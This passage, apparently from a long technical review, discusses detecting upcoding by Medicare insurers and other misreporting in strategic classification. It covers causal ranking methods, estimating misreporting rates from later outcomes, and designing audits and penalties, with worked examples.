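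The method also depends on two conditions from causal inference. Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, one insurer's enrollees do not differ from another's in ways that affect their diagnoses. This would fail if A attracted people with a family history of diabetes and the data did not include family history. Overlap means that every kind of person has some chance of enrolling with every insurer. If B enrolled nobody under 75, its records would not show how it codes 70-year-olds, and the model would have to extrapolate. An analyst can check the data for gaps in overlap but can't test exchangeability, because it depends on characteristics the data leave out.

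Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much gaming there is. If A and B each added another 5 points of false diagnoses, the difference between them would still be 3.3 points. And some insurer will rank first even if all of them are nearly honest.

### A test on simulated agents

Nobody knows the true λ of a real insurer, so Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. They created 20 agents with 500 people each. Every person had two characteristics that affected their chance of having the condition, and about 5 percent of people with average characteristics had it. To introduce confounding, they assigned sicker people to the agents that were less willing to game. They used 11 levels of confounding, from identical populations to very different ones, and generated 10 datasets at each level.

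They tested six versions of the causal method against random audits, a ranking by reported rate and three anomaly detectors. The detectors scored each person's characteristics and reported diagnosis, and the researchers ranked agents by their average anomaly score.

Under strong confounding, the best causal method ranked an average of 4.3 of the five worst offenders (86 percent) among its first seven agents. The nearest-neighbour detector, with k = 5, ranked 2.6 of them (52 percent) there. Seven random audits would find 35 percent on average. The standard deviation across datasets was 13.5 percentage points for the causal method and 21.5 for the detector.

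This version of the causal method fits one model to all the agents but gives extra weight to people who are unusual for their agent. A sick person counts for more if their agent serves mostly healthy people, which makes the agents' populations more alike. The table compares it with two other versions. DragonNet is a neural network with a separate output for each agent. The R-learner first predicts a person's diagnosis and agent from their characteristics, then looks for a link between the errors in the two predictions. Each number is an area under a curve, roughly the average share of the five worst offenders found as the number of audits goes from 1 to 20.

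| Version of the causal method | No confounding | Strongest confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted model | 0.614 | 0.837 |
| DragonNet | 0.755 | 0.696 |
| R-learner | 0.728 | 0.635 |

Without confounding, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.648, about the same as the weighted model, while DragonNet and the R-learner did better than both. Chang and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the weighted model does poorly here because the correct weights would all be equal, and any error in estimating them adds noise. Choosing a version is difficult in practice because an analyst with real data knows neither the true ranking nor how strong the confounding is.

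Another version, which matched each person with a similar person from the other agent, did poorly at every level. Each pair of agents had its own set of matched people, so the comparisons came from different populations and were harder to combine into one ranking.

### Why the anomaly detector did fairly well

Without confounding, the detector succeeded mostly because it gave higher scores to agents that reported more diagnoses, whether or not the diagnoses were false. Diagnoses were rare in the simulated data, so people who had one tended to have fewer close neighbours and higher anomaly scores. An agent that reported more diagnoses therefore had a higher average score. When all agents served similar people, the agents that reported the most diagnoses were also gaming the most.

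Chang and colleagues explain this using the variance of the reported diagnoses, which is r(1 − r) for a reported rate of r. The variance rises from 0.0475 at a rate of 5 percent to 0.09 at 10 percent, peaks at 50 percent, and then falls. An agent reporting the condition in 90 percent of its people therefore has the same variance as one reporting it in 10 percent, and a detector that relies on variance could rank the most extreme gaming as fairly ordinary.

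Confounding weakens the link between reported diagnoses and gaming. At the strongest level of confounding, ranking agents by reported rate scored 0.299, well below the 0.473 for random audits, because the agents most willing to game served the healthiest people. The anomaly detectors stayed slightly better than random.

The causal method works best where many similar people are close together, because it can compare how different agents treat them. Anomaly detectors have the most trouble there.

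However, the simulation favoured the causal method because the researchers built the data so that all the relevant characteristics were visible, the agents' populations overlapped and every agent followed the assumed formula. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real insurers. The simulated false diagnoses also had no telltale features, unlike the acute stroke codes that federal auditors found on a single doctor's record. Anomaly detectors would probably do better against gaming that has such features.

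The published description of the simulation also seems to contain an error. With its reward formula and λ values, every agent would report that everyone has the condition, so readers would need the researchers' code to reproduce the results.

### US states as agents

Chang and colleagues then applied the weighted model to real Medicare claims. Claims from private insurers are not widely available, so the researchers used traditional Medicare and treated the 50 states and the District of Columbia as the agents. Their sample contained 37,893 people, an average of about 740 per state. They excluded people who also qualify for Medicaid because Medicare uses a different payment formula for them, and including them would mean the agents no longer shared a reward.

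The model used 97 characteristics, including age, sex, racial category and the diagnoses recorded in 2018. It compared how often people with similar characteristics received a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. The true ranking of states is unknown, so the researchers checked whether the estimated ranking was related to 104 statistics about each state's healthcare system. The table shows the five strongest positive correlations. A positive correlation means that states with a higher value of the statistic ranked as more willing to game.

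| State statistic | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers | 0.294 | 0.036 |
| Number of for-profit hospitals for each non-profit one | 0.272 | 0.053 |
| For-profit share of hospice providers | 0.232 | 0.101 |
| Ambulatory surgery centres as a share of all providers | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| For-profit share of hospitals | 0.222 | 0.118 |

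Four of the five concern for-profit providers, which fits earlier researchers' suspicion that for-profit hospitals drive upcoding. But the correlations are weak. Even if none of the 104 statistics were related to the ranking, we would expect about two or three to show a positive correlation with a p-value below 0.05, and only one did. The four for-profit statistics probably also overlap, since a state with many for-profit hospitals may well have many for-profit hospices, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that many of the correlations are not statistically significant.

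These data may also contain little of the gaming that the method is meant to find. Chang and colleagues argue that doctors in traditional Medicare may add diagnoses to secure extra payment. Yet Zapzalka and colleagues, whose team includes all of those researchers, treat traditional Medicare claims as free of misreporting, reasoning that doctors there have no incentive to inflate diagnoses. If Zapzalka and colleagues are right, the ranking of states mostly reflects differences in health and medical practice.

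The 2018 diagnoses also came from the same healthcare systems that the researchers were judging. Heavy coding in 2018 would make a state's patients look sicker than they were, so the model would predict more diabetes among them in 2019. This could hide some of the gaming. An insurer that knew about the method could deliberately inflate its enrollees' earlier diagnoses to get the same effect.

### When good care looks like gaming

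The assumption that all excess diagnoses are gaming is the hardest to defend. Suppose two insurers serve identical populations in which 12 percent of people have diabetes. One screens carefully and truthfully reports the 11 percent it finds. The other screens less, finds 8 percent and invents enough cases to report 10 percent. The method would rank the careful insurer as more willing to game, although all of its diagnoses are true and a fifth of the other insurer's are false.

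Genuine change can cause the opposite mistake by hiding gaming. If an insurer's prevention programme lowered the true diabetes rate from 12 to 10 percent, the insurer could falsely report 12 percent and look just like an honest insurer that had prevented nothing.

Chang and colleagues recognise that differences in the quality of care could explain their results. Other methods share this difficulty. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), early work on strategic classification treated every response to a classifier as gaming, even studying harder to get into a school.

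Investigators of real insurers face the same ambiguity. In January 2026, a US Senate report suggested that some of the coding by UnitedHealth, a large private insurer, might amount to gaming. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the investigators reviewed about 50,000 pages of company documents and pointed to UnitedHealth's high average risk score, but cited no new evidence that the company had lied about its enrollees' health or broken the rules. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, likewise describe heavy coding by private plans as only "sometimes caused by" upcoding.

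The harm from a wrong ranking depends on how Medicare uses it. If Medicare uses the ranking to choose whom to audit, auditors can check the careful insurer's records and find that its diagnoses are true. The mistake wastes an audit and delays the discovery of the other insurer's false reports. If Medicare cut payments or imposed penalties based on the ranking alone, it would punish an insurer for finding illnesses that its competitor had missed.

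The objection is weaker when the aim is to correct payments rather than prove fraud, since thorough but truthful coding can also lead to overpayment. MedPAC's comparison of the ten largest insurers likewise counts true and false diagnoses together. Chang and colleagues' method adjusts for many more characteristics than MedPAC's, which should reduce confounding as long as the insurers have not inflated those characteristics too.

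Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, and that not everyone is equally able to respond to them. They add that individuals' gaming may reflect structural inequities. They recommend a trial period in which the method runs alongside existing audits and its results are visible but not acted on. The trial would also provide evidence that the study of US states lacks, because auditors could check whether insurers near the top of the ranking had more unsupported diagnoses.

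Zapzalka and colleagues address the objection in their follow-up study, *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*. They show that an estimate of an agent's effect on reported diagnoses combines misreporting with genuine change. They separate the two using later outcomes that depend on whether a person actually has the condition.

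## Estimating how many reports are false

A later outcome can expose a false diagnosis only if the condition itself affects that outcome, so an investigator needs to know what the condition causes. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) showed that a decision-maker who wants a classifier to encourage real improvement also needs causal knowledge.

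### Gaming and improvement in a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributions and engineering skill are correlated, and two graphs could explain why. The arrow runs from contributions to skill if contributing makes people better engineers, and from skill to contributions if better engineers are more likely to contribute. Applicants who learn of the rule will contribute more in either case, but they will become more skilled only in the first.

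The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = average skill after applicants respond to f − average skill before

If I(f) is above zero, the classifier encourages improvement. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues say that it encourages gaming.

A classifier can encourage improvement even if it uses only features that don't cause skill. A coding test measures skill without creating it, but some applicants will study to raise their score. In a version of one of the paper's examples, an applicant who increases study by a units and the test score by b units gains b, minus ½(a² − ab + 1.25b²) for the effort. The −ab term means studying reduces the effort needed to raise the score. The applicant does best by raising the score by 1 and study by 0.5, and if each unit of study adds a unit of skill, I(f) is 0.5. Without the −ab term, applicants would raise their scores by other means and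 not study at all.

Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose the company knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which. It hires a consultant who can always find a classifier that improves skill if one exists, and who says so if none does. The company asks for a classifier that improves skill when applicants can change only their contributions. If the consultant finds one, contributions must cause skill; otherwise, skill must cause contributions. The company could learn the direction of every arrow in the causal graph by asking the same question about every linked pair of variables. Correlations alone generally can't reveal those directions, so the consultant must have known something about causes.

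The proof assumes that the graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and that changing a cause can always raise the average of whatever it affects. Good incentives are still possible, because a decision-maker can learn about causes by experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives algorithms for linear models, which use agents' responses to decision rules as evidence about causes.

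### What a false report leaves unchanged

In the hiring example, applicants actually make the extra contributions, but Zapzalka and colleagues also allow for features that agents report falsely. Their graph includes a person's true condition, the condition that the insurer reports, and a later outcome such as death. Arrows run from the true condition to the report and to the outcome, but no arrow runs from the report to the outcome. An insurer therefore changes the risk of death if it prevents an illness, but not if it only adds a diagnosis code.

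People with false diagnoses should therefore die at the same rate as similar people without the condition. When an insurer reports them along with real patients, the condition looks less deadly than it is, and the size of the difference indicates how many reports are false.

### From a weakened effect to a rate

The misreporting rate is the share of an agent's positive reports that are false. Suppose an insurer reports a serious condition for 1,000 people. Fifty percent of people who really have the condition die within a year, compared with 10 percent of similar people without it, so its true effect on the risk of death is 40 percentage points.

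If 200 of the reports are false, about 400 of the 800 real patients die and about 20 of the other 200. That makes 420 deaths, or 42 percent. Compared with the 10 percent among people without a report, the apparent effect is only 0.32. The misreporting rate is

(0.40 − 0.32) / 0.40 = 20 percent

In this example, the condition has the same effect on everyone. When the effect varies between people, the general formula is

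misreporting rate = (τ′ − τ) / δ′

Here τ′ and τ are the true and apparent effects, averaged over people like those the insurer reported, and δ′ is the true effect averaged over people like those it did not report. Each false report replaces a patient with someone who doesn't have the condition, which lowers the apparent effect by the amount the condition would have harmed that person. δ′ is based on people without a report because they are typical of those who don't have the condition. If the true effect were 0.40 for the first group and 0.30 for the second, an apparent effect of 0.32 would imply a misreporting rate of 27 percent.

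The estimation has four steps:

1. In data believed to be free of misreporting, fit a model that predicts the outcome from people's characteristics and whether they have the condition. The true effect for a person is the difference between the model's predictions with and without it.
2. Fit the same kind of model to the insurer's data, using the reported condition. This gives the apparent effect.
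3. Average both effects over the people with a report and subtract the apparent effect from the true one.
4. Divide by the average true effect among the people without a report.

Zapzalka and colleagues proved that this recovers the misreporting rate under several assumptions. The insurer must report every true case of a condition that raises its payment and choose its false reports at random from the people without the condition. The data must record everything that affects both the condition and the outcome. The condition must have the same effect on similar people in both datasets.

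The insurer may not add false codes at random, since it might prefer to add them where they look believable. Suppose it chose people who were frail in ways the data did not record, and 20 percent of them died instead of 10 percent. The apparent effect would be 0.34, and the estimated share of false reports would be 15 percent, although the true share was still 20 percent.

A false report might also affect the outcome. *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort Using a Risk-Adjustment Model* warns that wrong codes can endanger patients if they lead to inappropriate follow-up care. Any resulting deaths would strengthen the apparent effect and hide some of the misreporting.

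### Why the method needs clean data

One can infer little about misreporting from an apparent effect of 0.32 without knowing the true effect. The true effect could be 0.32, with every report correct, or 0.64, with half of the reports false. Data from people or organisations with no incentive to misreport provide the true effect. These data can be anonymous and don't have to come from the agents whose reports are in question.

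Zapzalka and colleagues use traditional Medicare as the clean source. But according to the study of pneumonia patients, hospitals often receive more money when they record additional diagnoses. *Too Sick to be True?* suggests that a payment model for skilled nursing facilities may have brought similar incentives into traditional Medicare. If 10 percent of the diagnoses in the reference data were false, the measured "true" effect in the example would be 0.36 instead of 0.40, and the estimated misreporting rate would fall from 20 to 11 percent. The estimate would then be roughly how much more the insurer misreports than the reference group does.

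### Why weak effects make the estimate unstable

Dividing by the true effect magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose chance alone typically shifts the difference between the true and apparent effects by 0.02. This changes the estimated rate by 5 percentage points if the true effect is 0.40, but by 40 points if it is 0.05. Zapzalka and colleagues derive a formula for the variance in large samples, in which every term is divided by the second, third or fourth power of δ′. They advise investigators who can choose among several later outcomes to use the one that the condition affects most.

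The method therefore works best for conditions with severe consequences, which may not be the ones insurers can most easily exaggerate. In its newer payment model, Medicare dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that it considered especially open to strategic reporting. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, explain that the model is meant to limit payments for diagnoses only weakly related to enrollees' health. Such diagnoses are also likely to predict later outcomes poorly.

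### A test on simulated loan fraud

Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on data where they knew how many reports were false. They took the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 people from a real credit card dataset and simulated everything else: whether each person was employed, whether they reported a job, and whether they defaulted. One group, the clean data, reported honestly. In the other, some people without jobs claimed to have one, and in the standard setup 20 percent of the claims to have a job were false. People in the second group were also more likely to have really found jobs, so simply comparing reported employment between the groups would mix real change with misreporting.

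The researchers varied the amount of genuine change, the effect of employment on default, and the misreporting rate, and ran each version 100 times. The table summarises how the method and three alternatives performed.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Compares true and apparent effects, adjusting for characteristics | Correct on average in every setting, but with a wide spread when employment had little effect |
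| Compares effects without adjusting for characteristics | Generally wrong |
| Compares how often similar people in the two groups report a job | Correct only when there was no genuine change |
| One-class support vector machine | Gave the same estimate whatever the misreporting rate |

The researchers trained the one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector, on the characteristics and default outcomes of people in the clean data who really had jobs. They then applied it to people in the other group who claimed to have jobs, and used the share it flagged to estimate the misreporting rate. That share did not change as the true rate rose from 0 to 20 percent.

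Each false claim resembled records in the training data. A 40-year-old married graduate who falsely claimed a job looked like many who had one, and because some employed people had repaid and others had defaulted, neither outcome made the record unusual. Misreporting did change the default rate among people who claimed jobs, but an investigator can see that change only by comparing whole groups, and the detector checked whether each person's record was unusual.

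The causal method was also accurate in four other simulations with different causal graphs. In some, an unrecorded factor affected both which group a person belonged to and whether they had a job. The method needs to adjust for such a factor only if it also affects the outcome. For instance, if sicker people tend to choose a particular insurer, that insurer will have more patients who really have the condition, but this alone doesn't change how the condition affects each patient.

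The simulations followed the method's assumptions, so they test the calculation but not whether the assumptions hold elsewhere. In the published formula, having a job increases the chance of default. The estimator works the same whether a job raises or lowers that chance, but the simulated applicants are not very realistic.

### A test on people who switched insurance

The Medicare test used 166,539 people who had traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and joined a private plan in 2019. Their 2018 diagnoses came from traditional Medicare, so a private insurer could not have inflated them. The researchers adjusted for those diagnoses, along with age, race and sex. This avoids a weakness of the study of US states, where the same healthcare systems supplied both the earlier and later diagnoses. The clean data came from 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The later outcome was death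 in 2019.

Nobody knows the true misreporting rate, so the researchers used diagnoses that don't affect payment as a check. Insurers have no reason to invent these diagnoses, so their estimated misreporting rates should be close to zero. To keep the estimates reasonably precise, the researchers included only diagnoses that at least 1 percent of switchers had and that raised the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. Ten diagnoses qualified, two that don't affect payment and eight that do. The table shows the results, with the true effect averaged over switchers who did not have the diagnosis.

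| Diagnosis | Affects payment? | Switchers with it | True effect on risk of death | Estimated share false | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | 4,535 | 0.175 | −1.1% | −10.1 to 6.4% |
| Pleural effusion or collapsed lung | No | 5,601 | 0.153 | −1.8% | −7.4 to 1.2% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 2,646 | 0.276 | 14.8% | 3.2 to 24.8% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 3,338 | 0.270 | 16.5% | 5.4 to 24.1% |
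| Cardio-respiratory failure and shock | Yes | 6,292 | 0.247 | 4.4% | 1.4 to 14.6% |
| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | 1,684 | 0.194 | −1.7% | −10.9 to 16.9% |
| Sepsis | Yes | 4,309 | 0.190 | 14.7% | −0.6 to 19.2% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 7,868 | 0.130 | 2.7% | −3.1 to 13.3% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 2,395 | 0.129 | 21.4% | 2.6 to 31.1% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 3,230 | 0.117 | 8.7% | −3.9 to 19.8% |

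A true rate can't be negative, but an estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance. Both unpaid diagnoses passed the check. Zapzalka and colleagues concentrate on the two paid diagnoses with the strongest effects, cancer and malnutrition, and both estimates are clearly above zero. However, the intervals for four of the eight paid diagnoses include zero. The intervals are also wide. The one for malnutrition runs from about 180 to 800 false reports among 3,338.

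The alternatives did worse on the same data. The method that skipped the adjustment for characteristics estimated high misreporting even for unpaid diagnoses. The anomaly detector gave similar estimates for every diagnosis and insurer, as it had in the loan simulation.

The third alternative, which compares how often similar people receive a diagnosis, gave negative estimates for both the paid and the unpaid diagnoses. Private insurers apparently reported these conditions less often than traditional Medicare would have for similar people. In the raw numbers, malnutrition was also less common among switchers, at about 2.0 percent, than among those who stayed, at 2.5 percent. Zapzalka and colleagues cite evidence that private plans in general report malnutrition much more often, and they note that Medicare later removed it from the payment model. That supports their suspicion of this diagnosis,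 but the excess doesn't appear among these switchers. If some of the switchers' malnutrition codes were false, their rate of real cases must have been low enough to more than offset the false ones.

The researchers also estimated separate rates for five "insurers," the four largest companies and a fifth group that combined all the others. Two of the five had rates significantly above zero for the cancer category, and none did for delirium. The other three insurers may still have misreported cancer, because dividing 2,646 cancer reports among five groups makes each estimate less precise. The tests also do not establish that the two insurers misreport more than the other three, which would require comparing them directly.

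### When a true diagnosis looks false

The estimate depends most heavily on the assumption that a condition has the same effect in both datasets. Suppose an insurer reports only true diagnoses but treats its patients so well that the condition raises their risk of death by 0.32 instead of 0.40. The method would give an estimate of 20 percent false reports, the same as for the insurer that invented 200 of its reports.

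Early detection causes the same problem. Suppose an insurer screens its enrollees and truthfully reports 800 ordinary cases and 200 early ones, and the effect on the risk of death is only 0.10 for the early cases. The average effect is 0.34, so the method would estimate a misreporting rate of 15 percent, close to the estimates for cancer and malnutrition. The method can therefore distinguish an insurer that changes how many people are ill from one that adds false codes, but only if the first insurer doesn't also change how ill those people are.

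The unpaid diagnoses are some evidence against these explanations. If private insurers were better at keeping patients alive overall, delirium would probably look less deadly in their data too, and the estimate for it would be above zero. But two diagnoses can't rule out differences specific to other conditions. For example, people with the most advanced cancer might stay in traditional Medicare to keep their specialists. The cancer patients who switched would then be less likely to die, even if every diagnosis was correct. Delirium often comes on suddenly, so it would influence people's choice of insurance less.

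The cause matters less when the aim is to correct payments, because Medicare may still overpay an insurer that truthfully reports many early cases. But Medicare would not want to pay an insurer less because its patients had survived.

The limitation Zapzalka and colleagues stress most is unmeasured confounding, because no statistical test can rule it out. It would arise if something missing from the data, such as smoking, made people more likely both to have a condition and to die. If smoking exaggerated the condition's effect by the same proportion in both datasets, the exaggeration would cancel out when the formula divides one effect by the other. But if smoking raised the measured effect from 0.40 to 0.45 only in traditional Medicare, the estimated misreporting rate would rise from 20 to 29 percent.

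### Treatment as another later outcome

Few common conditions kill a large share of patients within a year. Neither vascular disease nor uncomplicated diabetes is on the list above, although both are typical codes that raise payments. An investigator could instead check whether patients receive treatment for the condition.

Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, used treatment rates to check a ranking of private insurance contracts by how heavily they coded diagnoses. Among 128,455 people who had switched from traditional Medicare, they measured how often those diagnosed with certain conditions, including diabetes with complications and Parkinson's disease, received a relevant drug or procedure. Diagnosed patients received these treatments less often under contracts ranked as heavier coders, as one would expect if more of those contracts' diagnoses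 were false or trivial.

Treatment is more ambiguous than death because the insurer can influence it directly. A contract might have a low treatment rate because the insurer invents diagnoses or restricts care for people who are really ill. Chang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't separate the two, and that the rankings don't prove improper reporting. They also found that switchers were a year younger and had slightly lower risk scores than people who had already been in private plans. Results for switchers may not apply to everyone, especially since a new insurer has had at most a year to add codes to switchers' records.

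### A rate without names

Even a perfect estimate of the misreporting rate doesn't identify which reports are false. In the example with 1,000 reports, 20 of the 420 people who died had a false diagnosis, and so did 180 of the 580 who survived. An investigator who checked only the survivors would find that 31 percent of their diagnoses were false, compared with 20 percent of all 1,000. But 400 of those survivors really have the condition, and nothing in the data used for the estimate separates them from the other 180.

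## Audits and penalties as part of the classifier's design

An audit checks the fact behind a report, for example by comparing an insurer's diagnosis code with the patient's medical chart. It can therefore identify false codes even when they look ordinary. Audits are expensive, so a decision-maker can usually check only some reports.

The prospect of an audit also affects what agents report. If a lender audits some applications, an applicant who misreports faces the manipulation cost plus an expected loss, which is the chance of detection multiplied by what the applicant would lose if caught. The lender can then discourage misreporting without raising its threshold.

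### Choosing whom to inspect

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied an agency that hands out a benefit and can afford a fixed number of audits. The agency already knows some facts about each person, such as welfare payments in government records. People report other facts themselves, such as a history of drug use. Lying costs nothing in this model unless the agency finds out, in which case the person loses the benefit, worth 1, and pays a fine c. Someone who would otherwise get nothing therefore gains from lying, on average,

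1 − (1 + c) × (chance of an audit)

With no audits at all, the agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything people report about themselves.

The agency doesn't need to audit a report if the known facts already show that the person qualifies. It should always audit a report that the known facts show to be impossible. Estornell and colleagues call the remaining approved reports suspicious, meaning that the person might have lied to reach the threshold. They proved that auditing every suspicious report with the same probability minimises the most anyone could gain by lying while everyone else is honest. If the agency audited some suspicious reports less often than others, liars would submit those.

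Suppose a lender has 1,000 suspicious applications and can audit 100, chosen at random. Each liar then has a 10 percent chance of being audited, so the fine must be at least nine times the value of the loan to make lying unprofitable. With 500 audits, a fine equal to the value of the loan would be enough. But if the lender audited only the applications with the highest anomaly scores, no fine would deter an applicant whose lie looked ordinary, because that applicant would not be audited.

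This result assumes that all lies are equally easy to tell and that everyone knows the audit policy. Concentrated audits can still work before agents adapt. In one such case, federal auditors found that 96 percent of the stroke codes in a suspicious group were wrong. Ranking insurers by their willingness to game also concentrates audits, but an insurer can't lower its rank just by making each false record look typical.

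The problem is harder when the agency has only k benefits and gives them to the people with the highest scores. If it catches one winner lying, the next person in line gets the benefit, so the gain from lying depends on everyone else's reports. Estornell and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard in this setting, even with four people. A simple alternative is to audit all k winners with equal probability. With B audits and a fine of c, the largest gain from lying exceeds the lowest any policy can achieve by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k, or by nothing if that number is negative. With 200 benefits, 100 audits and a fine of 1, nobody gains by lying.

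### Steering agents towards genuine change

Rejected applicants may be able to become qualified instead of misreporting. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) let each applicant choose between misreporting, genuine change and accepting the rejection. They proved that auditing all approved applications with equal probability most encourages genuine change. The same policy is best for a lender that cares only about profit, because applicants who really improve become good borrowers. The lender can apply it without knowing how much money or effort genuine change takes.

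In a simple example, the lender would reject all 1,000 applicants if they told the truth. A loan is worth 1, the fine is 1, and the cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the applicants. With an audit probability of p, misreporting costs 2p on average, so applicants who can become qualified for less than 2p do so.

| Audits | Applicants who really improve | Applicants who misreport | Total fines | Total spent on improving |
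|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| 400 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Total fines are highest at intermediate audit rates, where audits are common enough to catch many people but too rare to deter them. A lender that collects 80 in fines could be auditing far too little or nearly enough, so fines are a poor measure of success. Estornell, Chen and colleagues proved bounds on total fines that rise and then fall as audits increase. They found the same pattern in experiments that simulated applicants' choices on four datasets about income, law school and credit.

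The lender can also spend part of its audit budget on making genuine change cheaper, for instance by teaching applicants about personal finance. If spending b multiplies the cost of genuine change by s(b), the best split of a budget B maximises

(B − b) / s(b)

Suppose everyone values a loan equally, the lender's budget would pay for 9 audits, and s(b) = 1/(1 + b), where b is the amount spent on the subsidy, measured in audits. The lender should spend 4 on the subsidy and keep 5 audits. The number of audits divided by s(b) then rises from 9 to 25, so misreporting becomes less attractive than genuine change for more people, even though there are fewer audits. If some people value loans more than others, a profit-seeking lender and one that wants to maximise genuine change may choose different splits.

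### Explaining the rule

Applicants need to know what would qualify them for a loan to work towards it, but the same information helps people who want to misreport. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *To Give or Not to Give?* that profit-seeking institutions often withhold advice for this reason, especially because applicants can share it with one another. Withholding advice harms applicants, particularly those in sensitive groups. Subsidies for genuine change made institutions more willing to give advice.

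Audits can reduce the conflict between transparency and resistance to manipulation. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022), in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulated a bank that explains its threshold to rejected applicants with varying precision. Each applicant has a real income, which determines repayment, and a declared income, which determines the decision. Raising declared income alone is easier than raising real income, but the chance of detection grows with the gap between the two. The simulations suggest that precise explanations do much less harm when detection is effective.

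Barsotti and colleagues also let some applicants copy other people's behaviour instead of always choosing their own best response. Imitation could reduce faking and improve the bank's accuracy even when the bank gave precise explanations. But the bank's detection system is fixed in this model, so the simulations don't show how a bank should divide a limited number of audits.

### A price on each fakeable feature

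Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the decision-maker choose the classifier and the audits together. Their lender adds up weighted features and sets a separate detection probability for each feature that applicants can fake. Let g be the applicant's distance from the threshold, wⱼ the weight on feature j, cⱼ the cost of faking one unit of it, and pⱼ the probability of detection. Faking feature j then costs, on average,

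g · cⱼ / wⱼ + pⱼ · Δ

Δ is how much worse off the applicant is when caught than when they get the loan, so it includes both the lost loan and any penalty. The applicant compares this loss with making the easiest genuine change and with giving up on the loan.

In the example, the applicant is 1 unit short of the threshold and every feature has weight 1. The loan is worth 1 and the penalty is 1, so Δ is 2. The applicant can earn a credential, raise their real income, or fake their income or assets.

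| Option | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Really raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

An applicant who fakes assets when the chance of detection is 5 percent earns the credential instead when it is 40 percent. The costs of faking and of the credential are the same in both cases, so a model based only on those costs would predict the same behaviour.

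Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that the applicant stops faking a feature when p · Δ is at least as large as the saving from faking it. Faking assets saves 0.4 compared with the credential, so 20 percent detection is enough (0.2 × 2 = 0.4). Faking income saves 0.3, so 15 percent is enough. The lender has to check both features, because an applicant deterred from faking assets might fake income instead.

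Audits can keep out false applications without producing better borrowers. If earning the credential and really raising income each cost 1.5, more than the loan is worth, an applicant facing 40 percent detection would gain nothing by faking either feature and would give up.

### Keeping a feature that people can fake

Without audits, a decision-maker's main protection against an easily faked feature is to give it less weight, as in the Kenyan experiment with phone records, but this also throws away useful information. Audits can make it safe to keep relying on the feature.

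Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants hold a certificate, and only they would repay a loan. Anyone can falsely claim to have a certificate for less than the loan is worth. The lender gains 1 from each good loan and loses 1 on each bad one. Without audits, everyone claims to have a certificate. Approving them all would lose 400, so the lender does best by rejecting everyone. If audits are free, produce no false accusations and are frequent enough to deter false claims, the lender can approve the 300 certificate holders and gain 300.

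Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that auditing can recover the feature's full value in such cases. They also proved that the gain from auditing cannot exceed the value of the information in the fakeable features, so auditing a feature that carries little information achieves little.

The example depends on the feature having a maximum. The lender that used a single credit score could respond to gaming by raising its threshold from 0 to 1, because scores had no upper limit. A certificate, like a diagnosis code, is either present or absent, so the lender can't require more of it.

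### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Applicants also differ in what they would lose if an audit exposed them. Suppose faking saves everyone 0.4, but the loss Δ is spread evenly between 1 and 5. A 10 percent detection rate deters the quarter of applicants with the most to lose, 20 percent deters three quarters, and 40 percent deters everyone. Going from 20 to 40 percent requires as much extra auditing as going from zero to 20, but deters only the last quarter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved, under conditions on how Δ varies, that the best single audit rate can leave some gaming in place, so some remaining gaming doesn't mean the audits have failed.

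Choosing which features to check becomes much harder when applicants can switch between them and the lender has a fixed number of checks. Suppose 300 applicants could fake either income or assets, 250 could fake either assets or job title, and 250 could fake either income or job title. Checking one feature thoroughly stops nobody, because everyone has another option. Checking two stops at most 300 applicants, and checking all three stops all 800.

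With many features, the lender has to find the combination to audit that closes off every option for gaming for as many people as possible. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that this is NP-hard by showing that it includes the problem of finding the group of k points in a network with the most links between them. The difficulty comes from the combination of a fixed limit on auditing and overlapping options. If the lender can instead buy any amount of auditing at a constant price, an efficient algorithm finds the best plan. The problem can also be solved exactly when there are only a few features to audit. These results assume that the lender counts only the people who stop gaming. The problem's difficulty is unknown when the lender also gives full credit for catching those who continue.

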